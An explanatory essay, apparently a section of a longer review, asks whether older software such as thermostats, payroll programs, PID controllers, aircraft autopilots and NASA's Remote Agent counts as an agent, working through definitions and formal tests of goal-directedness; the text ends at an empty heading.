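# Do older algorithmic systems count as agents? Control software, software robots, malware, trading algorithms and recommender systems

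## What does it mean to ask whether a program is an agent?

In computer science, an agent is a system that senses an environment and acts on it over time toward some goal. Since the word spread through the field in the 1990s, researchers have disagreed about what more an agent needs, and much ordinary software falls in the disputed area. Long before language models, programs were running refineries, trading shares, filling in office forms, choosing what people watched and copying themselves across networks without a person directing each step. Whether those programs were agents depends on the definition. Some well-known definitions give odd results in simple cases, counting a household thermostat as an agent but not a far more complicated payroll program.

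Newer software has revived the question. In a language-model agent, a language model chooses successive actions, usually through software tools, to complete a task given in ordinary language. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, sums up the supposed novelty in a line: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". But Foster also grants that each separate property of the new systems has precedents, since some services already ran for long periods, some background programs acted unprompted and planning programs pursued objectives. Anyone who wants to know whether the new systems break with the old ones therefore has to settle what the old ones were. (The word "agent" also means someone who acts for another with permission, as an estate agent does; the question here concerns the first sense, something that acts.)

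Five terms recur in the definitions. The environment is whatever a system receives input from and acts on, physical or digital. A spam filter's environment is a mailbox. A policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what a system observes to what it does. An automatic door's policy is to open when something moves in front of it and close after a few seconds of stillness. The objective is the quantity or state that the makers built or trained the system to bring about, such as the set speed of a car's cruise control. Feedback means that what a system does changes what it later senses. A toilet cistern has feedback because the water that the valve lets in lifts the float that shuts the valve. Autonomy means operating without human direction or approval at each step. A washing machine is autonomous in this sense because it completes a cycle with nobody at the controls, even though its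 manufacturer fixed almost every step in advance.

### A definition that separates agents from programs

The most useful definition for older software comes from Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, who set out to find what distinguishes an agent from any other program. They went through ten definitions then in circulation and kept returning to the payroll program as a check. Several of the ten either let it in or left its status unclear. Their own definition has five parts:

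- The system is "situated within and a part of an environment". Being an agent is relative to that environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in the dark.
- It senses the environment and acts on it autonomously. No other entity has to feed it its input, or interpret and use its output.
- It does this over time, and not in a single run.
- It acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". This clause sounds more demanding than it is, because the agenda may consist of drives that evolution produced, as in animals, or of goals that a designer put there.
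- Its present actions affect what it senses later. This is feedback.

Franklin and Graesser say one could describe a payroll program as sensing the world through its input and acting on it through its output. But the program fails the last clause of their definition, because its payments do not normally change the records it will read next month. It also fails the requirement to act over time, because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again. They think most ordinary programs fail one or both of these conditions.

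The program's failure to run over time is easier to fix than its lack of feedback. If a programmer made the payroll program start itself on the last day of every month, someone could argue that it does run over time. Franklin and Graesser raise this same variation against a looser definition from IBM. The scheduled program would still lack feedback, because its payments never reach the timesheets. But its output only "normally" has no effect on its later input, and a different design could change that. If the program also read the company's bank balance, which last month's payments lowered, and held back bonuses when the balance was low, its output would affect its later input. Those few lines of code would bring it most of the way to being an agent.

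A thermostat already meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes a thermostat with a sensor that gives one of two signals, "too cold" or "temperature OK", two available actions, heating on and heating off, and two rules, each linking one signal to one action. The device sits in the room, runs continuously, has a target temperature and, by switching on the heating, usually warms the air that its sensor measures next. The heating may achieve nothing if somebody has left the door open, and Wooldridge treats this chance of failure as part of acting in all but the most trivial environments. Franklin and Graesser acknowledge that the result is odd, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". They place the thermostat at the bottom of a range that has human beings at the top, and note that a bacterium also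 qualifies.

Their third case, the spell checker, is the most instructive because its status can change while its task stays the same. A checker that a writer calls after finishing a page works much like the payroll program. It reads the text, reports the errors and stops. A checker that monitors the typing and corrects errors on the fly keeps running, and the text it reads next contains its own corrections. Franklin and Graesser judge that the second "might well be an agent". Both versions could use the same dictionary and the same code for recognising misspelled words. They differ only in how they connect to the text, so we can't say whether a spell checker is an agent without knowing how it runs. Labels such as "trading algorithm" and "recommender system" also name tasks, so they don't settle whether a program is an agent either.

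A program does not have to be clever to meet the definition. Franklin and Graesser list nine properties that writers on agents had mentioned, and hold that every agent has four of them: it responds to changes in time, controls its own actions, pursues goals and runs continuously. Learning from experience is optional, and so is flexibility, by which they mean that the agent's actions are not scripted. A system can therefore follow a script exactly, learn nothing, and still be an agent. They concede that the resulting class is too large to be useful until someone divides it further, and their own first division includes a category for computer viruses.

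### Wider and stricter definitions

Russell and Norvig (1995) give a still wider definition, the one most students of artificial intelligence meet first. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, calls an agent "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through effectors, the parts it acts with. Franklin and Graesser object that if the environment is whatever supplies input and takes output, receiving input counts as sensing, and producing output counts as acting, then every program is an agent, including a payroll program.

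Russell and Norvig accept very simple systems as agents. Their examples include the controller of an oil refinery, which reads temperatures and pressures and adjusts valves, and the square-root function on a calculator, whose percepts are keystrokes and whose action is to display a number. They even count a clock as a "degenerate" agent that perceives nothing. The goal need not exist inside the system, since it may simply be the standard by which outside observers judge the system's performance. They can be this inclusive because they regard the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, "not an absolute characterization that divides the world into agents and non-agents". A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* adds that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after receiving 2 + 2, but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

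On this view, asking whether the thermostat is really an agent is slightly confused, and it is better to ask whether describing it as one helps someone to design it or predict what it will do. Franklin and Graesser quote the remark and accept that any sharp definition must fail in borderline cases. They still want one because they are trying to classify software, and a term that applies to every program cannot help with that. The textbook is meant to teach people to build things, and a wide term does no harm for that purpose. But its influence now extends well beyond teaching. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents along with the academic literature, and traced most official definitions of AI models and systems to a few prominent sources, including a later edition of this textbook.

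*Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) gives a more demanding definition, which it calls the "weak notion" of agency. An agent in this sense is a computer system that operates without direct human intervention, has some control over its own actions and internal state, and responds in good time to changes that it perceives. It also takes the initiative in pursuing goals and interacts with other agents, possibly human ones, through some kind of communication language. A thermostat has no such language, so it appears not to qualify. In the later chapter, however, Wooldridge required social ability, responsiveness and initiative only of an *intelligent* agent, so a thermostat counts as an agent there, though not an intelligent one.

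Wooldridge and Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise" term without some discussion of its meaning. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, thinks this has happened and cites two papers from one AI conference as evidence. The agents in one are language models that a framework links together to make medical decisions, while those in the other are systems that learn games such as hide and seek by trial and reward. Bent would require any agent to have a lasting effect on its environment, pursue its goals by planning several steps ahead, and keep a representation of its surroundings from one interaction to the next. A thermostat falls far short of this because it has one fixed target and no plan. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also excludes thermostats, because they only compare the temperature with a set point and do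 not appraise what is significant, but it gives them partial credit for sensing the effect of their own switching.

### Feedback, discretion and adaptation

Changing definitions of "agent" have included and excluded the thermostat several times. Arguing over which definition is correct is unlikely to settle much about harder cases. Asking which of the disputed properties a given system has is more informative, and three of those properties matter most.

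One question is whether there is feedback, meaning that the system's actions change what it later senses. The thermostat's actions do, and the payroll program's normally do not. Even some very small programs are hard to classify. Wooldridge counts the Unix utility xbiff as an agent. It watches a user's incoming mail and changes an icon on the screen when there is something unread. Changing the icon affects the mailbox only if a person notices it and opens the mail. The definitions do not settle whether a loop that passes through a person counts as feedback, and the same doubt arises for any software whose output is meant for people to look at.

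A system has discretion to the extent that it determines how to do a task while it runs, rather than following what its designers fixed beforehand. The thermostat has almost none. A system does not have discretion merely because nobody wrote down its outputs. Russell and Norvig give a short program that finds square roots by repeatedly improving a guess. The programmer never had to work out that the root of 1.7 is about 1.304, but the specification permits only one answer for each input, and the code fixes how to reach it. Discretion in any interesting sense requires a task that can be done in several acceptable ways, with the choice among them still open when the program starts.

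The remaining property is adaptation, which means that the system would change its policy if its actions began to have different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a formal test of agency on this property. Its example is a heater that has been altered to cool the room. When the room is too cold, the thermostat turns the heater on, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat keeps the heater on. It has feedback and reacts to every change in temperature, but the rule by which it reacts never changes. Some animals also fail to adapt. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away during the journey, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. They use the case to explain a stronger sense of "autonomous", in which a system is autonomous only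 to the extent that its own experience, rather than built-in knowledge, determines its behaviour. Autonomy in this sense is close to adaptation, and a washing machine lacks it.

The answer about adaptation can differ between a finished system and its creation process, the designing or training that produced its policy. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, shows this most clearly. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, describe a loop that runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives some representation of the environment's state, $S_t$, and on that basis selects an action, $A_t$. One step later it receives a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, and finds itself in a new state, $S_{t+1}$, so that the history of the interaction begins

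$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, A_2, R_3, \dots$$

The learning procedure adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the long run, without anyone specifying which actions are right. This can mean accepting a poor reward now for better ones later. For instance, a heating controller might receive a reward every minute for a comfortable room, minus the cost of the fuel. After enough trials, it might learn to turn the heating on an hour before the household wakes, using fuel before anyone benefits, although no programmer wrote that rule.

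In reinforcement learning, "agent" refers to whatever chooses the actions in a feedback loop. Sutton and Barto explain in a footnote that they use "agent", "environment" and "action" where engineers would say "controller", "controlled system" and "control signal", because their terms mean something to a wider audience. Calling a learning program an agent is therefore not evidence that it has anything a controller lacks. Sutton and Barto also draw the agent's boundary differently for different purposes. They treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, which usually includes a robot's own motors and always includes the calculation of the agent's reward.

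When training ends, the policy is usually frozen. If someone then turns the heater into a cooler, the trained controller will generally behave as before, like the two-rule thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy. The thermostat likewise fails their test on its own but passes when combined with its creation process, because designers who knew that the heater cooled the room would probably have built a different thermostat.

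## Can a formal test tell an agent from a mere device?

Several formal tests of agency descend from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways an observer can predict a thing's behaviour. In the physical stance, the observer works from the laws of physics and the state of the thing's parts. In the design stance, the observer relies on knowing what it was built to do. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to want and believe in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer seldom knows the program well enough to use the design stance, and could never calculate the next move from the voltages in the chips. Assuming that the computer will play a good move works much better. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that an object meets Dennett's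 criterion for an intentional system if assuming it behaves rationally is useful for predicting what it does, whether or not it "really" has beliefs.

An observer gains nothing by treating a falling stone as an agent. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that "wanting to reach the ground" does not explain why the stone follows a parabola, while Newton's laws give the parabola directly. The paper contrasts the stone with AlphaGo's policy network, the part of DeepMind's go-playing program that proposes a move from the board position. The network can play well without searching ahead, so in one sense it merely reacts. But a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a good deal. A system can therefore react by a fixed rule and still be easiest to describe as an agent.

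The thermostat lies between the two. Dennett called it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues put it on a "knife edge" because its mechanical description, "if the temperature is below the set point, start heating", is about as simple as its goal description, "keep the temperature close to the set point". Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a fuller version of the goal description, in which the thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm it.

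Bennett then adds a "unity condition", which requires that a system's goal unite behaviours that its mechanics do not. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. A physiologist would probably find no mechanism that is common to all these episodes and absent from the rest of the animal's behaviour, so only the goal unites them. The thermostat does badly by this standard because it has one kind of input and one switch, and a description of the mechanism already covers everything it does.

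### Weighing two descriptions

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs, then compares two explanations for them.

The first explanation is that the system is a device, a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. The observer does not know which rule, and so averages over many candidates, giving each a weight in advance. Statisticians call such a weighted average a mixture. The second explanation is that the system is an agent with some goal. For each candidate goal, the observer works out which actions would best achieve it in that environment, and assumes that the agent takes a best action most of the time but errs with some probability $\epsilon$. Since neither the goal nor the error rate is known, the observer averages over both. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

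$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the probability that the mixture of agents gives to the recorded behaviour and $M_d$ the probability that the mixture of devices gives to it.

The test depends heavily on the weights. One general choice is to include every computable device and give shorter programs more weight. But that set contains a program that can imitate any agent, so describing an agent as a device adds at most that program's fixed length, and the contrast between agents and devices weakens. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider weights that also penalise long computations. Because this could make everything look like an agent, they also suggest a handicap for agents.

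The experiments avoid these difficulties by using a small grid world, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. Each candidate agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Each candidate device's next move depends only on the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. There are 24 combinations of these two facts, called "contexts".

A small case that does not appear in the paper shows how the formulas work. Suppose the triangle takes ten straight steps toward the red balloon, and each step is the only best move. An agent that wants the red balloon and errs with probability $\epsilon$ would do this with probability $(1-\epsilon)^{10}$. Averaging over all error rates from 0 to 1 gives 1/11. Red is only one of four equally weighted goals, so the agent likelihood is about 1/44, or 0.023. (This ignores the other three goals, which could only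 raise the figure.) For the device, treat all ten steps as a single context with four possible moves. The paper's formula then gives

$$M_d=\frac{3!\,10!}{13!}=\frac{6}{11\cdot 12\cdot 13}\approx 0.0035.$$

The probability that the triangle is an agent is $0.0227/(0.0227+0.0035)$, or about 0.87.

The agent explanation predicts the record better because an observer who uses it has less to learn. An observer who treats the triangle as a device has to learn which of four moves it makes, and so gives the first move a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6 and so on. An observer who has guessed the right goal already knows which move to expect and only has to learn how reliable the agent is, so the probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Having to guess the goal divides the agent explanation's overall probability for the record by four, but ten steps of better predictions are enough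 to make up for this.

If the ten steps fall into two contexts of five, with a single move throughout each, the device likelihood has one factor per context and equals $(3!\,5!/8!)^2=(1/56)^2$, or about 0.0003. The agent likelihood does not change, so the probability of "agent" rises to 0.99. Even a split of nine steps and one raises it to 0.95. The triangle is no cleverer than before, but the probability rises because the device explanation now needs a second rule while one goal still explains every step, which is Bennett's unity condition in numerical form.

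The results in the grid world mostly fit intuition. When Orseau and colleagues had the triangle run in circles for 25 steps, the odds were roughly 300 million to 1 in favour of "device". A direct path to the magenta balloon gave odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of "agent". A roundabout path to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps where 36 would have done, raised those odds to about 100,000 to 1. A long, inefficient pursuit of a distant target can therefore be stronger evidence of a goal than a short, perfect one. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, both explanations did badly, and "device" came out ahead with a probability of 0.92.

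Two of the results depended on the observer's assumptions as well as on how the triangle moved. When the triangle turned each time it met a wall, the verdict was "device", and the paper remarks that people are less tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls" once someone states the simple rule. But the only goals the observer could consider were the four balloons, so the test included no candidate agent that wanted to avoid walls. In another trial the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. An observer who assumed that agents never change goals would have judged it a device, but one who allowed for occasional changes judged it an agent with near certainty.

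The paper does not apply its formulas to a thermostat, but the calculation is short. Suppose an observer records 100 correct decisions, fifty when the reading was "too cold" and fifty when it was "temperature OK". Two readings and two actions allow only four fixed rules, and each rule matches one of four goals: keep the room at the set temperature, keep it away from the set temperature, make it as hot as possible, or make it as cold as possible. If the observer gives each rule the same weight and the same allowance for error as its matching goal, the mixture of rules is identical to the mixture of goals, and the probability of "agent" stays at exactly one half however long the record grows. If the observer instead uses the grid world's device model, which learns the response to each reading separately, the probability rises to about 0.93.

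### Changing what the actions do

One of Kenton and colleagues' two objections to this approach is that it cannot work where only a few behaviours are possible, because mentioning a goal cannot shorten a description that is already as short as it can be. The grid-world formulas confirm this. When a single step leads toward one balloon and each of the other three calls for a different move, both mixtures give that step a probability of exactly 1/4, so the observer learns nothing from it.

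The other, more serious objection is that the calculation considers only what a system actually does, and a system can do the best possible thing by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. The firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. This difference is why Kenton and colleagues base their own test on adaptation.

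Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy. The mouse ends up on the side it aimed for with probability $p=0.75$ and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse aims right, its chance of finding the cheese is

$$0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.1=0.70,$$

against 0.30 if it aims left. The test is to change $p$ or $q$, give the mouse a chance to find out, and see whether its choice changes. Working through the combinations gives:

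| Chance of landing on the side aimed for | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese when aiming right | Better aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | right |

A clockwork mouse that always rolls right would also find the cheese 70% of the time under the original conditions, so nobody could tell it from the real mouse by its record. Once the cheese is mostly on the left, the clockwork mouse keeps rolling right and finds it 30% of the time, while a mouse that adapts switches sides and gets back to 70%.

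The method can also distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. Suppose the experimenters stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that wants cheese will then stop adjusting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means.

The mouse must have a chance to find out about the change. If the experimenters move the cheese once, without warning, neither a mouse nor a person could respond. The change has to persist over many rounds for the mouse to learn. Anyone who applies the test to software therefore has to decide how long to wait, and whether learning that happens outside the running program counts.

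The second decision explains the split verdicts on thermostats and reinforcement learning policies. They generally fail the test alone and pass only when the process that created them counts as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different requirement, that an agent represent how its actions relate to outcomes. It lists fixed heating and cooling by temperature thresholds as showing no adaptation.

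However, including the creation process makes the test very easy to pass. If a plumber chose the rock to fit the pipe, the rock and the plumber together are an agent, because the plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe. Almost any tool passes in the same way, and we learn something about the plumber but hardly anything about the rock. Reinforcement learning is a more interesting case because the training process is itself a program, which adapts the policy without a person redesigning anything. The boundary between a system and its creation process blurs further when a company keeps retraining a recommender system while people are using it.

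### From a verdict to a measure

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on the causal test but find two faults in it. It gives only a yes-or-no answer, and it relies on someone having labelled certain variables as "mechanisms", meaning settings such as $p$ and $q$ that govern how other things behave. The theory doesn't define which variables count as mechanisms, so whether the test identifies the same mouse as an agent depends on whether the diagram includes those variables.

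Their own measure returns to Dennett's idea of prediction. It compares how well an observer can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal, more or less competently, with how well the observer would do by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction is then also 80%, and the score, in natural logarithms, is

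$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln\tfrac12\approx -0.50+0.69=0.19.$$

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that moved at random would score zero, as would any system with no influence over the goal.

A working thermostat makes the right choice every time, so relative to the goal of keeping the room at the set temperature it gets the full score on this measure, 0.69 per decision. A broken thermostat that leaves the heating on all the time scores zero relative to the same goal, provided that the room is too cold exactly half the time. A thermostat whose heater has begun to cool the room makes the wrong choice every time, but it also scores 0.69, because MacDermott and colleagues count a policy that reliably defeats a goal as just as goal-directed as one that reliably achieves it. They note that adding a minus sign would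 fix this. Even with the sign, the score describes behaviour only under the conditions in which someone observed it. An observer could not have predicted the thermostat's failure from its good record before the change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions, as the causal test does, may help to tell true goals from spurious ones.

How well a system does at a task also depends on its abilities, and Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove that influence. They define goal-directedness as

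$$\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{best performance possible with the system's own capabilities}-\text{random performance}}.$$

One measure scores how fully a system uses its abilities on a task, so a poor builder who makes full use of poor skills scores 1. In tests in March and April 2025, language models had to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. Most scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements, even though they had shown the ability to measure when that was the whole task. A thermostat should score 1 by the same definition, since it always does the little it can. The measure therefore gives no reason to exclude a system for being simple.

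All of these measures rely on behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that behaviour is not enough, partly because repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. They had a language model move through text mazes toward a goal square, and in some mazes they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves went toward it. Someone who watched only those moves might conclude that the model wanted keys. The researchers also trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read information from the network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and its goal, and traces of plans several moves long. A thermostat contains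 no comparable map or plan, only a set point and a temperature reading.

Inspecting a system's internals does not always reveal its goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. This is an obstacle to a universal goal detector, but it does not contradict the maze result, where the researchers studied the activity of one network and already knew what they were looking for.

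### Does the verdict depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their examples are easy to answer. For example, they imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese, where wandering at random pursues cheese as well as anything else would, but MacDermott and colleagues give that mouse a score of zero. Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to dismiss. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its run looks the same in each case. Similarly, a thermostat may "aim" at a temperature in the room or only at its own sensor. Warming the sensor with a lamp would separate those two goals, but some finer distinction would always remain untested.

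*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes the most general version of the argument. It starts from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. The paper argues that each of these properties depends on a reference frame, a set of commitments the observer makes beforehand.

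The boundary is the property that most clearly depends on a choice. A person using a stick to feel the way may or may not include the stick, and a thermostat may or may not include the heater. The argument about the source of action relies on a concession by Kenton and colleagues that the causal test depends on which variables are in the model. If the modeller leaves the cheese out of the mouse example, the test will identify a position on the ice as the mouse's goal. Goals depend even more on choice, because one can describe any system as pursuing whatever it happens to do. One could say that a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of being a rock. Finally, whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat adapts if switching on in the cold counts, but not if only a new rule counts.

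Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary but leave open how to choose among frames. Their examples show only that a system can count as an agent under one plausible frame and not under another. It does not follow that all frames are equally good, or that the answer within a frame is a matter of taste. Anyone can check, for example, whether a finished thermostat will change its rule when the heater starts to cool, and it will not.

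Their frames also combine two kinds of choice that should be kept separate. Some are assumptions about how the system works, which evidence can test. The triangle that changed course toward a second balloon looked like a device to an observer who assumed that agents never change their minds, but the assumption that they sometimes do predicted the path far better than either alternative. The thermostat's score of 0.93 fails the same check. Over the 100 recorded decisions, the simpler device model predicts the behaviour about thirteen times as well as the flexible one, so an observer who compared the two would return to one half. Other choices define the question itself, and no experiment can settle them. Examples are whether "the thermostat" includes its designers and whether switching on in the cold counts as adaptation. People have to state these choices, and many disagreements about thermostats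 arise because they don't.

A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but that doesn't make speed arbitrary. The comparison makes agency seem somewhat better defined than it is, because physics has exact rules for converting a speed between frames, while agency doesn't yet have even a precise definition of a frame. Abel and colleagues leave that definition to future work. Until someone supplies it, two verdicts on whether a system is an agent are comparable only if they rest on the same choices.

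Later papers disagree about whether this is acceptable. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) accepts that statements about agency are always relative to a description, but still calculates exact results for a toy world once the description is fixed. In biology, *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes replacing all-or-nothing attributions of agency with testable claims about a stated scale. One of its conditions is that a system regenerates the parts that keep it going, which no thermostat does. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) looks for something inside the system that initiates action. It argues that if an outside agent has to draw the line between a system and its environment, then something must draw the line around that agent too, and so on without end. This regress is a problem for the view that observers create agency, but less of a problem for a test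 that needs only a written list of variables, since a machine could apply such a test as well as a person could.

Comparing a refinery controller with a worm or a trading algorithm requires using the same frame for all of them. It is reasonable to treat the running program as the system, consider its creation separately, and count only a change in the rule itself as adaptation.

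## How much does autonomous control software decide for itself?

Russell and Norvig's refinery controller is one of many autonomous control programs. Others fly aircraft, run spacecraft and drive taxis. These programs differ greatly in how much they decide for themselves.

### A controller with three terms

The standard industrial feedback controller works from the error $e(t)$, which is the set point minus the latest reading. It computes its output $u(t)$ as

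$$u(t)=K_p\,e(t)+K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau+K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

Engineers call this a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the error that has built up over time, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses the three constants, known as gains, and an operator chooses the set point.

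Suppose a vessel of liquid is at 90 degrees and should be at 100. It loses 4 degrees a minute, and each percentage point that a steam valve is open adds 0.1 degrees a minute. The proportional, integral and derivative gains are 5, 1 and 1. The controller takes one reading a minute, so it uses a running sum of the errors as the integral and the latest change in the error as the derivative.

| Minute | Temperature | Error | Proportional term | Integral term | Derivative term | Valve opening (%) |
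|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 92.0 | 8.0 | 40.0 | 18.0 | −2.0 | 56.0 |
| 2 | 93.6 | 6.4 | 32.0 | 24.4 | −1.6 | 54.8 |
| 3 | 95.1 | 4.9 | 24.6 | 29.3 | −1.5 | 52.4 |
| 12 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 40.5 | −0.1 | 40.5 |

At first the proportional term accounts for most of the valve opening. By minute 12 that term is almost zero, and the integral term is holding the valve about 40% open. That is enough to replace the lost heat, and nobody gave the controller the figure. Without the integral term, the temperature would settle at 92 degrees, because only a lasting error of 8 degrees would keep the valve 40% open. If cold weather raised the loss to 6 degrees a minute, the running sum would grow until the valve was 60% open, again without anyone intervening.

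The loop's formula gives exactly one output for any history of readings, just as a square-root program gives one answer for any number, although the result can look like judgement. Running unattended for years is evidence of autonomy but not of discretion, because a loop like this can do so without ever choosing between two acceptable ways of doing its job.

### Autopilots and the power to overrule

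An aircraft autopilot nests loops of this kind. To hold an altitude, an outer loop compares the measured height with the height the pilot selected and calculates how steeply the aircraft should climb or descend. An inner loop moves the control surfaces until the aircraft does so. The autopilot measures far more than the valve controller, including airspeed, heading and the tilt of the aircraft. But the crew or a stored flight plan supplies the targets, and engineers have fixed both the loops and the conditions for switching between them, such as when to stop climbing and level off.

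Some aircraft software can also counteract the pilots' inputs. Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. As first designed, it relied on one sensor at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor it was using gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the crews tried to raise it, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

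MCAS could overrule the pilots and had a great deal of power over the aircraft, but it had almost no discretion. It followed a short conditional rule, which left it no more choice than the valve controller has. The crashes also show that a system designed with feedback can lose it in operation. Lowering the nose should have brought the reading down and stopped MCAS, but the false reading stayed high.

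### A spacecraft that received goals

Operators normally send a spacecraft long sequences of timed commands, which a large ground team has checked against every known constraint. In May 1999, a program called the Remote Agent took over the ion engine, the camera and several other systems on Deep Space 1, a NASA probe for testing new technology. Its operators gave it goals instead of timed commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that the stored list had only two goals. The spacecraft was to spend an hour a day working out its orbit and to run the ion engine for at most twelve hours.

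Three programs turned those goals into commands. The planner began with the goals and a model of what each spacecraft activity required and ruled out. For example, running the ion engine required 2,416 watts and a steady heading, and ruled out taking pictures at the same time. The spacecraft had to photograph asteroids to work out its orbit, so the planner got a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software, scheduled the pictures, and added the turns that would point the camera at each one. When a choice led to a conflict, the planner backed up and tried another. A plan took 50 to 90 minutes to produce.

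The executive carried out the plan, breaking each task into commands as it went. A goal in this program was a state to maintain over a period. If the plan required a device to be on from noon until two, and the executive found it off at one o'clock, the executive would do whatever was necessary to turn it back on. The plan also gave ranges of times, so that a small delay would not disrupt the rest of the plan.

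The diagnosis component, Livingstone, monitored the commands the executive sent and used its own model of the hardware to predict what the sensors should show after each one. If the readings disagreed, it searched for the most likely set of faults that would explain them, and then for the most efficient way to restore whatever the executive needed. In one test scenario, a thruster valve stuck shut and the spacecraft drifted off its heading. Livingstone could infer from the drift that one of two valves had failed, but not which one, so it recommended a control mode that would work in either case. *A Model-Based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) presents Livingstone's design as a kind of feedback controller that works with logical statements instead of the numbers a PID controller uses.

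The three programs handled faults at two levels. If the camera failed to switch on, the executive would get a remedy from Livingstone and try it, perhaps by resetting the device or sending the command again. Each task had some time to spare, so the planner would not be involved. If every remedy failed, Livingstone would report that the camera was unusable. The executive would then discard the rest of the plan and put the spacecraft in a standby state, and the planner would write a new plan that met the goals as well as the damaged spacecraft could.

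The same software could run with much less freedom. Bernard and colleagues list six "autonomy levels". At level 2 the executive ran a sequence of commands from the ground, at level 3 it carried out a plan that people had prepared on the ground, and at level 6 the spacecraft made its own plans. Even at level 2, the spacecraft could work through its sequence without anyone approving each command. Although these are called autonomy levels, the spacecraft mostly gains discretion between levels 2 and 6.

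### The flight test

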